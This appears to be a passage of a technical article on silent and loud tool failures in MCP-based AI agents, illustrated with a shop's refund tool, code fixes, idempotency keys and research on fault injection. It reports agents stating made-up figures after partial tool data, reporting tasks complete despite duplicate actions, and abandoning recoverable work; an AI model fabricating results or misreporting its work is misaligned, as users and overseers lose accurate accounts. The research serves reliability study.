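A fault reaches an issue tracker only after somebody notices it. A crash is easy to notice and usually produces an error message to paste into the report. The 40-cent refund may go unnoticed until the customer reads a bank statement and complains to the shop. The complaint may go to the same agent, which looks up a record that reads "refunded, 40". If a human investigates, they may well suspect the model first.

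The effects that Islam and colleagues recorded show the same tendency. Crashes made up 60.6% of the cases on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub. Silent failures, in which the agent didn't do its task and left no log of the failure, made up 1.6% and 5.6%. Another 15% to 17% of cases on the two sites involved a complete but incorrect output. Silent failures may be rare, or they may be common but seldom noticed, and it's impossible to tell which from reports alone.

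The researchers also excluded some reports. Taraghi and colleagues dropped 309 that were stale, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. This suits a catalogue of confirmed faults, but it may leave out intermittent faults, which are especially hard to reproduce. Owotogbe and colleagues used only closed reports. They found servers that returned a well-formed success response after doing the wrong thing, but they don't say how many.

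Two of their examples show how ordinary such failures can be. A server that stores notes returned an empty result for addresses containing an underscore, although matching notes existed. In Apache APISIX, a program that manages traffic between other programs, an administrator set one logging component not to record the contents of responses, but a second component had the opposite setting, which overrode the first, and the contents were logged. In the shop, a fault like the first would be a `look_up_order` function that finds nothing when an order number contains a hyphen, so the agent would tell a customer that the order doesn't exist.

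All three studies drew on public sources, but the shop would log bugs in its refund function in its own records. The studies may therefore describe shared, general-purpose tools better than private functions like this one, which account for most of Anthropic's tool traffic.

Researchers can inspect the code directly instead of waiting for reports. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers written in Python. Their program, DCIChecker, collects each tool's description and schema, along with the code that runs when a host calls the tool. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks whether the code matches them. One tool described as providing weather forecasts actually fetched exchange rates.

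The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked whether a tool's description and code were consistent, the model caught only 47% of the mismatches in a set of real tools that people had checked. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it caught every mismatch, but 21% of its warnings were false. DCIChecker therefore asks both questions and, if the answers differ, has the model weigh the two arguments and decide. On the same set, this method caught 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its warnings were correct.

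DCIChecker found a mismatch between description and code in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description. Such tools appeared in 35% of the servers. The most common problem, at 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description that listed abilities the code lacked. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere.

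The true share of mismatched tools may be somewhat higher. A manual check of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so if it missed mismatches at the same rate throughout, the share among tools with descriptions would be about 13%, though that estimate rests on only five misses.

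The count also includes descriptions that are merely vague, which may not cause failures. 8% of the servers contained 60% of the mismatches, so an agent that uses well-kept servers will encounter fewer of them. Still, mismatches affect roughly one tool in ten, which suggests that quiet faults are more common than the issue trackers indicate. DCIChecker might not catch the refund bug, because it follows calls up to three levels deep in the server's own code, but not into the payment service's code. If nothing in the shop's code mentions cents, the model has little evidence that "dollars" is wrong.

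### Repairing the refund tool

The easiest fix is to put the unit in the name. If the schema calls the parameter `amount_usd` and the payment code calls its variable `amount_cents`, a line that passes one as the other looks wrong to a reader. The shop could ask the model for cents instead, but the model would have to multiply by 100 on every call, which ordinary code does more reliably.

A name doesn't convert anything, so the rest of the function has to change too:

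```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount_usd):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return failure("order_not_found", money_moved=False)

    amount_cents = round(amount_usd * 100)
    if not 0 < amount_cents <= order.refundable_cents:
        return failure("amount_not_refundable", money_moved=False)

    refund_id = payments.refund(order.charge_id, amount_cents)
    record = payments.get_refund(refund_id)
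    if record.amount != amount_cents:
        return failure("amount_mismatch", money_moved=True,
                       recorded_cents=record.amount)

    return {"status": record.status, "refunded_cents": record.amount}
```

The conversion now happens in one place. The code uses `round` because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In Python, 19.99 × 100 comes out slightly below 1,999, so cutting off the fraction would cost the customer a cent.

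Before issuing a refund, the tool's function confirms that the order exists and that the amount is positive and no larger than what the shop can still refund. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that a server validate its inputs against the schema before running a tool. The host may already do so, but a server that several hosts use can't rely on every host to do so. The limit on the amount would block a model's request for $4,000, but it would not have caught the original bug, because 40 cents is within the permitted range.

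After the payment, the function retrieves the recorded amount from the payment service and compares it with the intended amount. If the conversion were missing, the recorded amount would be 40 instead of 4,000.

This check works only if the developers know that the record is in cents. If they believed that the service used dollars throughout, they would expect to find 40, and the faulty refund would pass. A comparison that doesn't depend on units avoids the problem. After a full refund, none of the original charge should remain, but after a refund of 40 cents, the service would still show 99% of it as unrefunded. For a partial refund, the function can compare the share of the charge that the service has returned with the share of the order's price that the customer was due.

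Reading back happens after the payment, so it can't prevent the first wrong one. But it exposes a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the shop can learn of the fault from one customer instead of hundreds. It also gives the model better information. The original function ignored the payment service's reply, so it would have returned "refunded" even if the service had returned "declined" without raising an error. The new version returns the status from the record, so the model can report a pending refund as pending.

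**Structured errors.** A bare message such as "Error 500" doesn't show whether the customer was paid, and repeating the call could pay them twice. The `failure` helper here returns a fixed code, a field showing whether money moved and, where relevant, the recorded amount. MCP reports faulty protocol messages and tool failures differently, and Owotogbe and colleagues advise servers to keep the two separate. A declined refund is a tool failure, so it belongs in the tool's result, marked as an error.

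A **contract test** checks whether two parts of a system agree about what passes between them. In the refund tool, the schema must agree with the function, and the function must agree with the payment service.

For the first, developers can generate the schema from the function's parameters, so that names and types always match. Taraghi and colleagues gave 14 labels to mismatches between a tool's declared parameters and the inputs it received. Generating the schema wouldn't have helped with the refund, because a programming type such as "number" doesn't specify a unit. The generated schema also depends on what developers write down. MCP's Python kit can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, and Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers don't realise this. They found 2,170 tools with no description.

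A test of the second agreement would have caught the refund bug. It would call `issue_refund` with 40 and confirm that the payment service records 4,000 cents. Developers often replace an outside service with a stand-in during tests, because this is faster and moves no money. But if the same developers write the stand-in, they will probably make it expect dollars, and the test will pass despite the bug. The test needs to use the payment company's test environment, or at least a response recorded from it.

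Taraghi and colleagues recommend two further kinds of test. One starts the server exactly as the host would, because many faults come from paths and settings that happen to be correct on the developer's own machine. The other feeds the tool bad responses from the services it depends on, including empty, incomplete and oversized ones. A useful test for the refund tool would simulate a payment service that makes the payment and then returns an empty reply.

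### What automated testing has found

Fuzzing looks for problems that developers didn't think to test for. It runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and records which ones break it. Traditional fuzzers produce mostly meaningless strings, which are of little use for testing an agent whose users write ordinary sentences. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) ran one well-known fuzzer on an agent tool for several hours without getting a single realistic example. Their own system, ToolFuzz, combines fuzzing with a language model and looks for loud and quiet failures in different ways.

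To find loud failures, ToolFuzz first searches for inputs that crash the tool when it runs without the agent. A language model then turns each input into a request a user might plausibly make, and ToolFuzz gives that request to the agent to see whether the crash happens again. The main example is a map-search tool that returned an error for queries of 100 characters or more. The tool's description didn't mention a limit, so it contained nothing that would lead a model to shorten a long address.

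Quiet failures are harder to detect because ToolFuzz has no correct answer to compare against. It therefore generates several versions of the same request and checks whether the agent calls the tool with equivalent arguments, whether the tool returns equivalent results, and whether the agent's answer matches a language model's prediction. A request counts as a failure only if it fails all three checks. With the map tool, a search for a grocery store near San Jose found nothing, while a search for a supermarket there found ten. This happened because the sample code searched for buildings only if the query contained certain words, such as "supermarket" or "library", and sent everything else to a search for natural features.

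Milev and colleagues used ToolFuzz to test 32 tools from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and 35 that they had written or adapted for the study. ToolFuzz found 20 times as many failing inputs as two simpler methods that asked a language model to suggest test cases. A single bug, such as an undocumented length limit, can cause many inputs to fail, so this result shows that ToolFuzz is much better at provoking failures, but not that it finds 20 times as many bugs.

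This test would probably miss the refund bug. "Refund $40 on order 4812" and "give me back forty dollars for order 4812" would likely lead to the same call and the same wrong result, and the agent's answer would look right to another language model. The error appears only in the payment record.

The software kits that developers use to build MCP servers can also have bugs. These kits are supposed to reject incoming messages that break the protocol's rules. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the official Python and TypeScript kits do so. For machine-readable rules, its program looks for the matching check in the kit, then sends the kit a value that breaks the rule. For rules written only in prose, a language model reads the relevant functions three times, and a vote across the three readings decides whether a required check is missing. A further stage examines each suspected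 fault in its wider context and, where possible, tests it by running code.

MCPGuard confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit, and the kits' developers reproduced them. One gap involved `costPriority`, a number a server sets to show how much a model's cost matters. The protocol requires a value from 0 to 1, but the Python kit accepted 1,001. The final stage was essential for the prose rules, where it confirmed only 5 of the 39 possible gaps the language model had flagged. It confirmed 27 of the 44 possible gaps flagged for machine-readable rules.

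The official test suite for MCP had found none of these gaps, and both kits passed all 42 checks that applied to them. The suite sends mostly valid messages to a running server and observes its behavior, so it seldom reveals how the server would handle an invalid one. Tests that use invalid values can also miss these gaps if the test program uses the same kit as the server. The test program's half of the kit may block a bad value before it is sent, so the server's check never runs.

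Most of the confirmed gaps look minor. Of the 27 that concern machine-readable rules, 21 are missing format checks, mainly for web addresses, and they do harm only if later code uses the value without checking it. The researchers also tested the kits against the November 2025 version of the protocol, which is no longer current. But gaps in a kit do reach the servers built on it. When Sun and colleagues sent malformed web addresses to 32 public servers as part of the opening exchange, all 32 accepted them. Some developers had evidently added their own checks for data requests. Of the 21 servers that supported such requests, 15 rejected a malformed identifier, 5 looked for it and reported finding nothing, and one accepted it.

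The shop's own schema could have the same problem. Suppose its developers add a maximum of $500 to `amount_usd`. The model will usually keep to the limit, but a larger refund could still go through unless some code enforces it. The developers can test this by using a program that doesn't share the server's kit to send the running server a $501 refund request for a test order worth $600, then checking whether the payment service's practice environment records a refund.

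## What does an agent do when a tool fails or returns a wrong result?

An agent might call `look_up_order` when the shop's database is down, or the database might return the wrong order total. To handle this well, the agent has to notice the problem, change its plan and still reach the right outcome, without repeating the call that failed. Agents can manage one of these steps and fail at another. One agent might read the error correctly and then send the same call five more times. Another might miss the wrong total and still refund the right amount, because the customer mentioned the price. If a test records only whether the agent finished the task, its results don't show which steps the agent got right.

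### Noticing loud and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the steps separately. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL in simulated file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts. These simulations run as ordinary code, so a program can compare their final states. A layer of software between the agent and the tools broke one call per run. Three of the four faults were loud: the call timed out, the tool became unavailable, or the tool rejected a parameter name as if a developer had changed it. In the fourth, quiet fault, the call succeeded but the layer altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

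Kraishan tested six models, in three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair reasons at length before it answers, and the other doesn't. Of the 1,920 runs, Kraishan excluded 226 in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Kraishan then gave another language model the affected call, its result and the agent's next words, without saying whether there had been a fault, and had it judge whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

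| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three loud faults had almost identical rates, from 91.2% to 91.6%, although each calls for a different response. The agents evidently reacted to the error message itself and were much less reliable at judging a result's content.

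In the last row, agents complained about more than a quarter of correct results, so some of their complaints about wrong values in the row above were probably coincidental. If false complaints are equally common whatever the tool returns, agents recognised only about 44% of the wrong values.

Some of the misses were probably unavoidable. If a share price comes back 20% too high and nothing else in the conversation mentions the price, the agent has nothing to compare it with. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that in fault-injection tests generally, two runs can contain the same fault while the agent sees evidence of it in perhaps only one. The 40-cent refund is one such case, because the faulty tool copied the model's own amount into its result.

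Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models treated the tool result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the models they were paired with, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The Qwen pair accounts for much of these differences, and three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule about reasoning models.

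*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) seems to contradict this. When four agents were prevented from reasoning before each action, the share of runs that ended in a wrong answer stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The two results may be compatible, because Kraishan's measure depends on what the agent wrote after the fault. A model that noticed a problem while reasoning but didn't mention it could count as having missed it. Kaynar and colleagues graded only the final answer. Neither study tested this explanation, but together they give little reason to turn reasoning off.

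### What counts as recovery

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated environment ended in exactly the same state as in a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. But language models vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so even a harmless fault should show a recovery rate of about 63%. Fault-free runs matched 84.4% of the time for the Claude model without reasoning and 41.7% for three of the other models.

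| Fault | Same end state | Same tool called three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | not measured | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |

A timeout lowered recovery by less than four points compared with ordinary variation, and that difference could be chance. It seems to ruin 40% of runs only when the comparison is with a perfect score. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan writes that calls after the fault behaved normally, so another attempt might have worked, but an agent that has been told a tool is unavailable has little reason to try it again.

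The layer changed only what the agent saw, and the score covers only the state of the environment. If the shop's agent told a customer that a $40 order had cost $60 and then did nothing else, it would get full marks, so the 60.4% for wrong values doesn't mean that quiet failures are harmless.

The agents seldom got stuck repeating an identical call, and made three identical calls in a row in less than 2% of the runs with a fault. They often returned to the same tool, but usually with different arguments.

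### When the agent has the evidence and answers anyway

Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on real files, databases and a local web server across 2,100 runs with faults. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied access to a file, 78% of runs ended with an honest report of failure and 15% with a made-up answer. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% ended with a made-up answer. In one case, an agent received half of the sales records, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. A further test kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents made up answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16% when it returned an explicit denial.

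A host can sometimes find such errors by asking the same service additional questions. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, examined 15 public research databases. Eleven of them answered at least one plausible mistake with a normal-looking but wrong result, often because they ignored a search filter whose name was slightly wrong. The researchers' system, SilentGuard, checks counts with simple arithmetic. For the shop's orders from last week, the check would be

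$$N(\text{refunded}) + N(\text{not refunded}) = N(\text{all orders})$$

If the shop had 900 orders and refunded 30, the two searches return 30 and 870, which add up to 900, and the check passes. If the database ignores the refund filter, both searches return 900, the sum is 1,800, and the host detects the error.

Warning the agent about the failed check barely helped. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault when they had no protection, and in 70.1% when they had a warning. The agents had processed the warning, since their stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. A prompt that also allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the host withheld the bad value, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. For three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna,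 withholding the value cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

Those figures are for faults the check was designed to catch. On new types of fault, the host's checks reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. SilentGuard also prevents wrong answers mainly by making the agent decline to answer, so the user often doesn't get the right number.

A warning works better if it includes a next step for the agent. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached notes to suspicious results, naming the broken rule and listing other tools the agent could use. On tasks with injected faults, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, but the gain disappeared when the notes left out the list of tools.

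General instructions in the prompt have had mixed results. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and detection hardly changed. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced made-up answers after explicit errors but not after partial data (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). But *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect from a prompt about possible tool failures. When a tool's first result was wrong but raised no error, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks with the standard prompt and 43% with the new one. Kraishan's result is weak evidence against prompting in general, because it comes from one prompt and two models in the same family.

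### Faults taken from real bug reports

In Kraishan's experiment, each type of fault occurred equally often by design. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) instead based their mix of faults on what developers report. They collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and filtered them down to 57,240 threads. GPT-4o sorted these by the type and duration of the failure. Two researchers sorted a sample of 117 threads by hand in the same way and agreed closely. About 14,800 threads described a failure, and 13,824 of those were clear enough to use.

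| Failure | Share of the mix |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% |
| Wrong content in a valid format | 13.7% |
| No response at all | 8.2% |
| Content of the wrong type | 4.0% |
| Small mistake in the content | 1.4% |
| Late response | 1.5% |

Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between the host and the MCP server and produces these failures in the same proportions. The researchers ran each of 25 tasks three times for every combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions. That made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults switched on. Another model graded the results. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23.

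This result depends heavily on how long the faults last, and 91.3% of the faults in the mix are permanent. MCP-Injector draws a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent one affects every later call in the run, whichever tool the agent tries. So in about two-thirds of the runs with faults switched on, every tool call returned an error. The score of 3.23 therefore mostly reflects what agents can do with no working tools. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile, because people are more likely to report a persistent bug than one that goes away. The experiment provides almost no evidence about brief outages, since only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent.

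The grading also penalised some sensible behaviour. One agent scored zero after telling the user that its map search wasn't working and offering to try another way. Another scored 9.8 for fulfilling a unit-conversion task because it worked out the answers from memory instead of calling the tool.

The agents often didn't seem to recognise that a fault was permanent. In the written reasoning the researchers examined, the model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters, then changed them slightly or tried a similar tool. The longest run of retries was 12 calls to the same failing tool.

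### Larger and newer models

Iannillo and colleagues compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Under faults, the larger model kept almost the same share of its normal score as the smaller one. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points less to 37 points more, so there could be a substantial effect in either direction. The two models also scored about the same without faults, so the tasks were unlikely to reveal an advantage for the larger one. The comparison can't establish the effect of scale because it covers only two models from one family.

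Wider comparisons suggest that models get better at handling tool failures as they get larger, but slowly. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) found in *Hell or High Water* that GPT-4o and other models of that period struggled to find an alternative when a function stopped working, and that size helped only a little. Zhu and colleagues estimate that fault tolerance improves with model size 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance.

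Recent models handle some explicit errors very well. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents created issues and reports on a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects, while a program injected errors. In the latest tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case where recovery was possible, with or without advice. The tasks were simple because the prompt supplied the text to enter.

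Advice sometimes made things worse. When GPT-4o mini reached a temporary request limit, a message that listed the unfinished steps and ended "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete" lowered its overall success rate by 8.3 points compared with a neutral reminder to continue. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the agent given the advice reported that it couldn't finish and made no further calls, although waiting a few seconds would have been enough. In an earlier experiment, similar advice also lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by about 8 points. The contrast with the 70% of wrong counts from the GPT-5.6 models suggests that newer models have improved much more on failures that produce an error message than on those that don't.

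### The refund that may already have gone through

A timeout is a loud failure, but it leaves out the most important fact. Suppose that one mug in order 4812 arrived broken and the shop owes the customer $15 of the $40. The agent calls `issue_refund`, the payment service sends the money, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The host reports a timeout. The agent tries again, the second call succeeds, and the customer receives $30. The payment service has no reason to object, because the total is still below the original $40. (With a full refund, a service that tracks what remains of the charge would reject the second attempt.)

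The agent would also see the same timeout message if the first request had never arrived, in which case retrying is correct, or if the request were still waiting in a queue.

An agent can check the payment record before retrying, but the check can miss a request that is still in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this precaution in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models, including gpt-6-astra and claude-opus-5.5. When the action had finished and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and then the original request also went through. The best of the nine models, gpt-6-astra, repeated the action in 25% of such runs.

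No amount of checking can fully solve this. Suppose an agent always retries within a time *T* if it finds no payment, as it must if the customer is ever to get a refund that failed. Let *δ* be the delay before the original request goes through, and *λ* the time a finished payment takes to appear in the record. If

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then every check before the retry looks exactly as it would if the first request had never run. The agent therefore retries, and the customer is paid twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With simulated delays of up to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking still got only 84% of runs exactly right.

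Automatic retries make duplicate actions more common. Many software libraries resend a request after a timeout without notifying the program that uses them. When Li added this behaviour, the share of faulty runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before the model saw any error. The final reports did not reveal the duplicates either, and in 90% of the runs that had one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

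### Idempotency keys, and who should create them

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a request. The payment service stores the key with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. According to Li, Stripe returns an error if a key is reused with different parameters.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out what happens in each of the situations that a timeout can hide. Applied to the refund, their analysis gives the following number of payments:

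| What happened to the first request | No retry | Retry with the same key | Retry with a new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It is still in progress | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It ran, but the record doesn't show it yet | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only a retry with the same key always leads to one payment, so the agent doesn't need to know whether the first request went through. A new key marks the retry as a separate refund, so it gives no more protection than no key.

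Li's agents used keys readily when a tool accepted them. With keys available for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In tests with requests still in progress, agents reused the original key for 432 retries, and none caused a duplicate. In two cases, the agent invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. More often, agents made the mistake of sending the first request without a key, which led to duplicates in 68% of 56 cases.

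A model can also pick up the wrong key from its context. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases, compared with all 40 when the invalid key was absent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the valid key every time.

It is therefore safer for ordinary code to create the key and keep it out of the model's output. The shop could build it from the order and the specific item:

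```python
def refund_item(order_id, item_id, amount_cents):
    key = f"refund:{order_id}:{item_id}"
    actions.save(key, amount_cents, status="started")
    refund = payments.refund(order_id, amount_cents,
                             idempotency_key=key)
    actions.save(key, amount_cents, status=refund.status)
    return refund.status
```

If the model calls this function twice for the same mug, both requests carry the same key. The `call_id` from the model's message would work as the key only when the host itself repeats a call. If the model writes a second call after the timeout, that call has a new `call_id`.

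*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, the arguments and a block of time. If the host recomputes such a key for each attempt, a retry just after the block ends gets a new key and may pay twice. Refunds for two broken mugs at the same price could also get the same key, so the customer would be paid for only one mug. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) has the host give each intended action its own identifier and derives the key from that identifier and the arguments.

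Keys also expire. The service in Liu and colleagues' test guarantees to keep them for 24 hours, and a retry after that could pay again. If the payment service doesn't support keys, the host can check the record and pass any uncertain case to a person. In Li's tests, agents that had no way to check usually asked a human, and they caused fewer duplicates (13%) than agents that relied on an incomplete record (about 30%).

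### When only part of the job is done

A key prevents a second payment, but it doesn't show the shop whether the first one went through. If the support software crashes right after the payment, it restarts with a record that still lists the payment as "started". Xu simulated such crashes with 96 recorded model responses to compare safeguards. In 200 cases where the system crashed after the action or received the same request again, simpler versions repeated the action 117 times and the full version never did. When Xu removed the step that checks the outcome with the outside system, no action was repeated, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 crashes after an action.

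After a restart, the shop's software should therefore look up each unfinished action at the payment service. This reliability slows the system down. Xu's full system, which also kept tamper-proof records, handled about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest version. That matters little for a shop with a few refunds a minute but could be a problem for a busy system.

Many tasks also need several tools. To deal with the broken mug, the agent might refund $15, cancel a scheduled replacement, and email the customer. If the refund succeeds and the cancellation fails, starting over risks a second refund. The host should record the result of each step and repeat only those that didn't finish, each with its own key. The same applies to a single tool that handles a list. When a request to add several records timed out halfway, some of Li's agents sent the whole list again and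 duplicated the first half. With a key, the service resumed where it had stopped and created no duplicates.

If a step can't be completed, the shop may need to reverse the earlier ones with new actions that offset their effects, which engineers call compensating actions. If the warehouse has already shipped the replacement, for example, the shop could charge the $15 back to the card or ask the customer to return the new mug. If the shop charges the card, the customer has still seen money arrive and leave again. For the same reason, Li counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it.

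Some actions can't be fully undone by a compensating action. The agent can send a correction, but it can't take back an email that promised both a refund and a new mug, so it makes sense to send the email last, once the records confirm the refund and the cancellation. A compensating action can also time out, so it needs its own key and its own entry in the shop's records.

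## Do tool bugs cause most agent failures?

There is a good argument for blaming the tools when an agent fails. Capable models get most individual calls right, but the code behind those calls has bugs like any other software. A bug like the one that pays 40 cents instead of $40 affects every refund, and the model usually can't detect it. If that is typical, most agent failures come from tool bugs, and buying a better model won't fix them.

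Whether tool bugs cause most agent failures depends on whether failures are measured by defects found, tasks failed or harm done. These measures can give different answers. For example, a shop might fix ten tool bugs in a month that each spoiled one conversation, while its model picked the wrong order in a hundred others. A single mistake of either kind might do more harm than all the rest together.

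### Whose fault is a failed refund?

"Tool bug" is also a loose term. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the root cause of a failure as the first departure from a correct run and assign it to the responsible part of the system. Applied to the shop, this rule assigns different causes to failures that look much the same to the customer.

| What happens | Where the fault lies |
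|---|---|
| The model requests a refund on order 4821 instead of 4812 | The model |
| The call is correct, but the code pays 40 cents | The tool's code |
| A misleading description of `credit_customer` leads the model to give store credit instead of a card refund | The tool's description |
| The shop offers no tool for exchanges, so the agent can't arrange one | The set of tools |
| The agent does everything right, but a test marks the run as failed | The grader |

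Only the 40-cent payment results from a coding error. The misleading description and the missing tool are also the developers' responsibility, but there the code does what its author intended. A more capable model can sometimes work around those two problems, for example by asking the customer whether store credit would do, but it can rarely work around wrong code.

### Evidence that the model fails more often

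*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 6,900 agent failures by type. The benchmark, first published in February 2026 and later revised, gives each of 20 models 1,000 tasks that draw on 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers, including Slack, GitHub and Google Maps. The requests never name a tool, and each task comes with 6 to 37 tools, most of them unneeded. One task asks for the abstract of a research paper and the start date of the user's most successful advertising campaign, so the agent has to search both a paper archive and a Notion database.

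A model passes if its answer covers at least 75% of the facts on a list prepared for the task. Pass rates ranged from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Meta's Muse Spark. Another language model then classified each failed run by its main cause.

| Main cause | Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing | Understanding and reasoning | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | Understanding and reasoning | 15.1% |
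| Combined correct results wrongly | Understanding and reasoning | 12.0% |
| Called no tool | Tool calling | 10.5% |
| Didn't recover from a tool's error | Tool calling | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | Tool calling | 9.0% |
| Misread a result | Understanding and reasoning | 7.6% |
| Gave the right tool wrong arguments | Tool calling | 6.9% |
| Stated a fact that no tool had returned | Understanding and reasoning | 4.1% |
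| Reasoned wrongly from correct data | Understanding and reasoning | 4.1% |
| Ignored a stated condition | Understanding and reasoning | 1.7% |

Failures of understanding and reasoning add up to 63.3%, and failures of tool calling to 36.7%. Every cause in the table is an error by the model, so the 36.7% doesn't measure tool bugs. It counts failures where the model called the wrong tool, called a tool badly or didn't call one at all.

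The judge also had no way to record a tool bug, because it had to pick one of the 11 causes. If a server had returned a wrong number and the model had repeated it, the judge would have had to attribute the failure to the model. Only the failures to recover, at 10.3%, start with an error from a tool, and some of those errors came from the model's own bad arguments. Raj and colleagues would label some of these runs differently, because they instruct their judge to attribute a fault in the environment to the environment, even if the agent then handled it clumsily.

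MCP-Atlas shows that models make many mistakes after their tools have returned the right data, but it can't show what share of failures comes from tools. The kinds of mistakes differ between models. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41.4% of its failures, while the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 3.6%. But GPT-5.5 misunderstood the task or combined results wrongly in 43% of its failures, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4.

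The errors look similar when a test checks what the agent did as well as what it said. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027), in *OfficePrism*, built 420 office tasks in a simulated company with 75 employees. In one, the agent has to find the head of the design department and turn on an out-of-office message for that person's main email account. One of the best combinations of model and host program, Moonshot's Kimi K3 running in DeepAgents, failed 101 tasks. Of the failures that appeared in the database, 60% involved writing to the wrong record or entering a wrong value. In another 28%, the agent never made the required change, and in 11% it made a redundant one.

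When the agent gave a wrong answer, it had typically chosen the wrong one of two records with similar names or searched with a slightly wrong filter.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) looked for tool errors in an agent that works in a terminal, writing commands that contact a company's software without ready-made tools. They gave it 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT support, and studied the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent ran into errors at about the same rate in the tasks it failed as in those it completed. The researchers, who work for ServiceNow, conclude that unreliable tools didn't drive the failures, because the agent generally recovered from individual errors.

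That is reasonable evidence about failures that produce an error message, for one model on one platform. An error rate doesn't count failures that produce no error, and the same study describes an important one. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user. The agent found what looked like the right address for this feature and received a reply reporting success, but nothing changed, because the feature depends on browser cookies. The agent failed all ten tasks that needed the feature, which is roughly 11% of the about 87 tasks it failed out of 330. It is debatable whether this is a bug, because the feature works for a person using a browser.

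### Tools that work but don't fit the task

The best evidence in these studies that the tools are at fault has little to do with coding errors. Bechard and colleagues also found that agents using a popular open-source MCP server for ServiceNow, which offered 83 tools, did far worse than agents running the same models in a terminal.

| Model | Success with the 83 tools | Success in a terminal | Reduction in failures |
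|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 73.6% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% | 79.1% | 75% |
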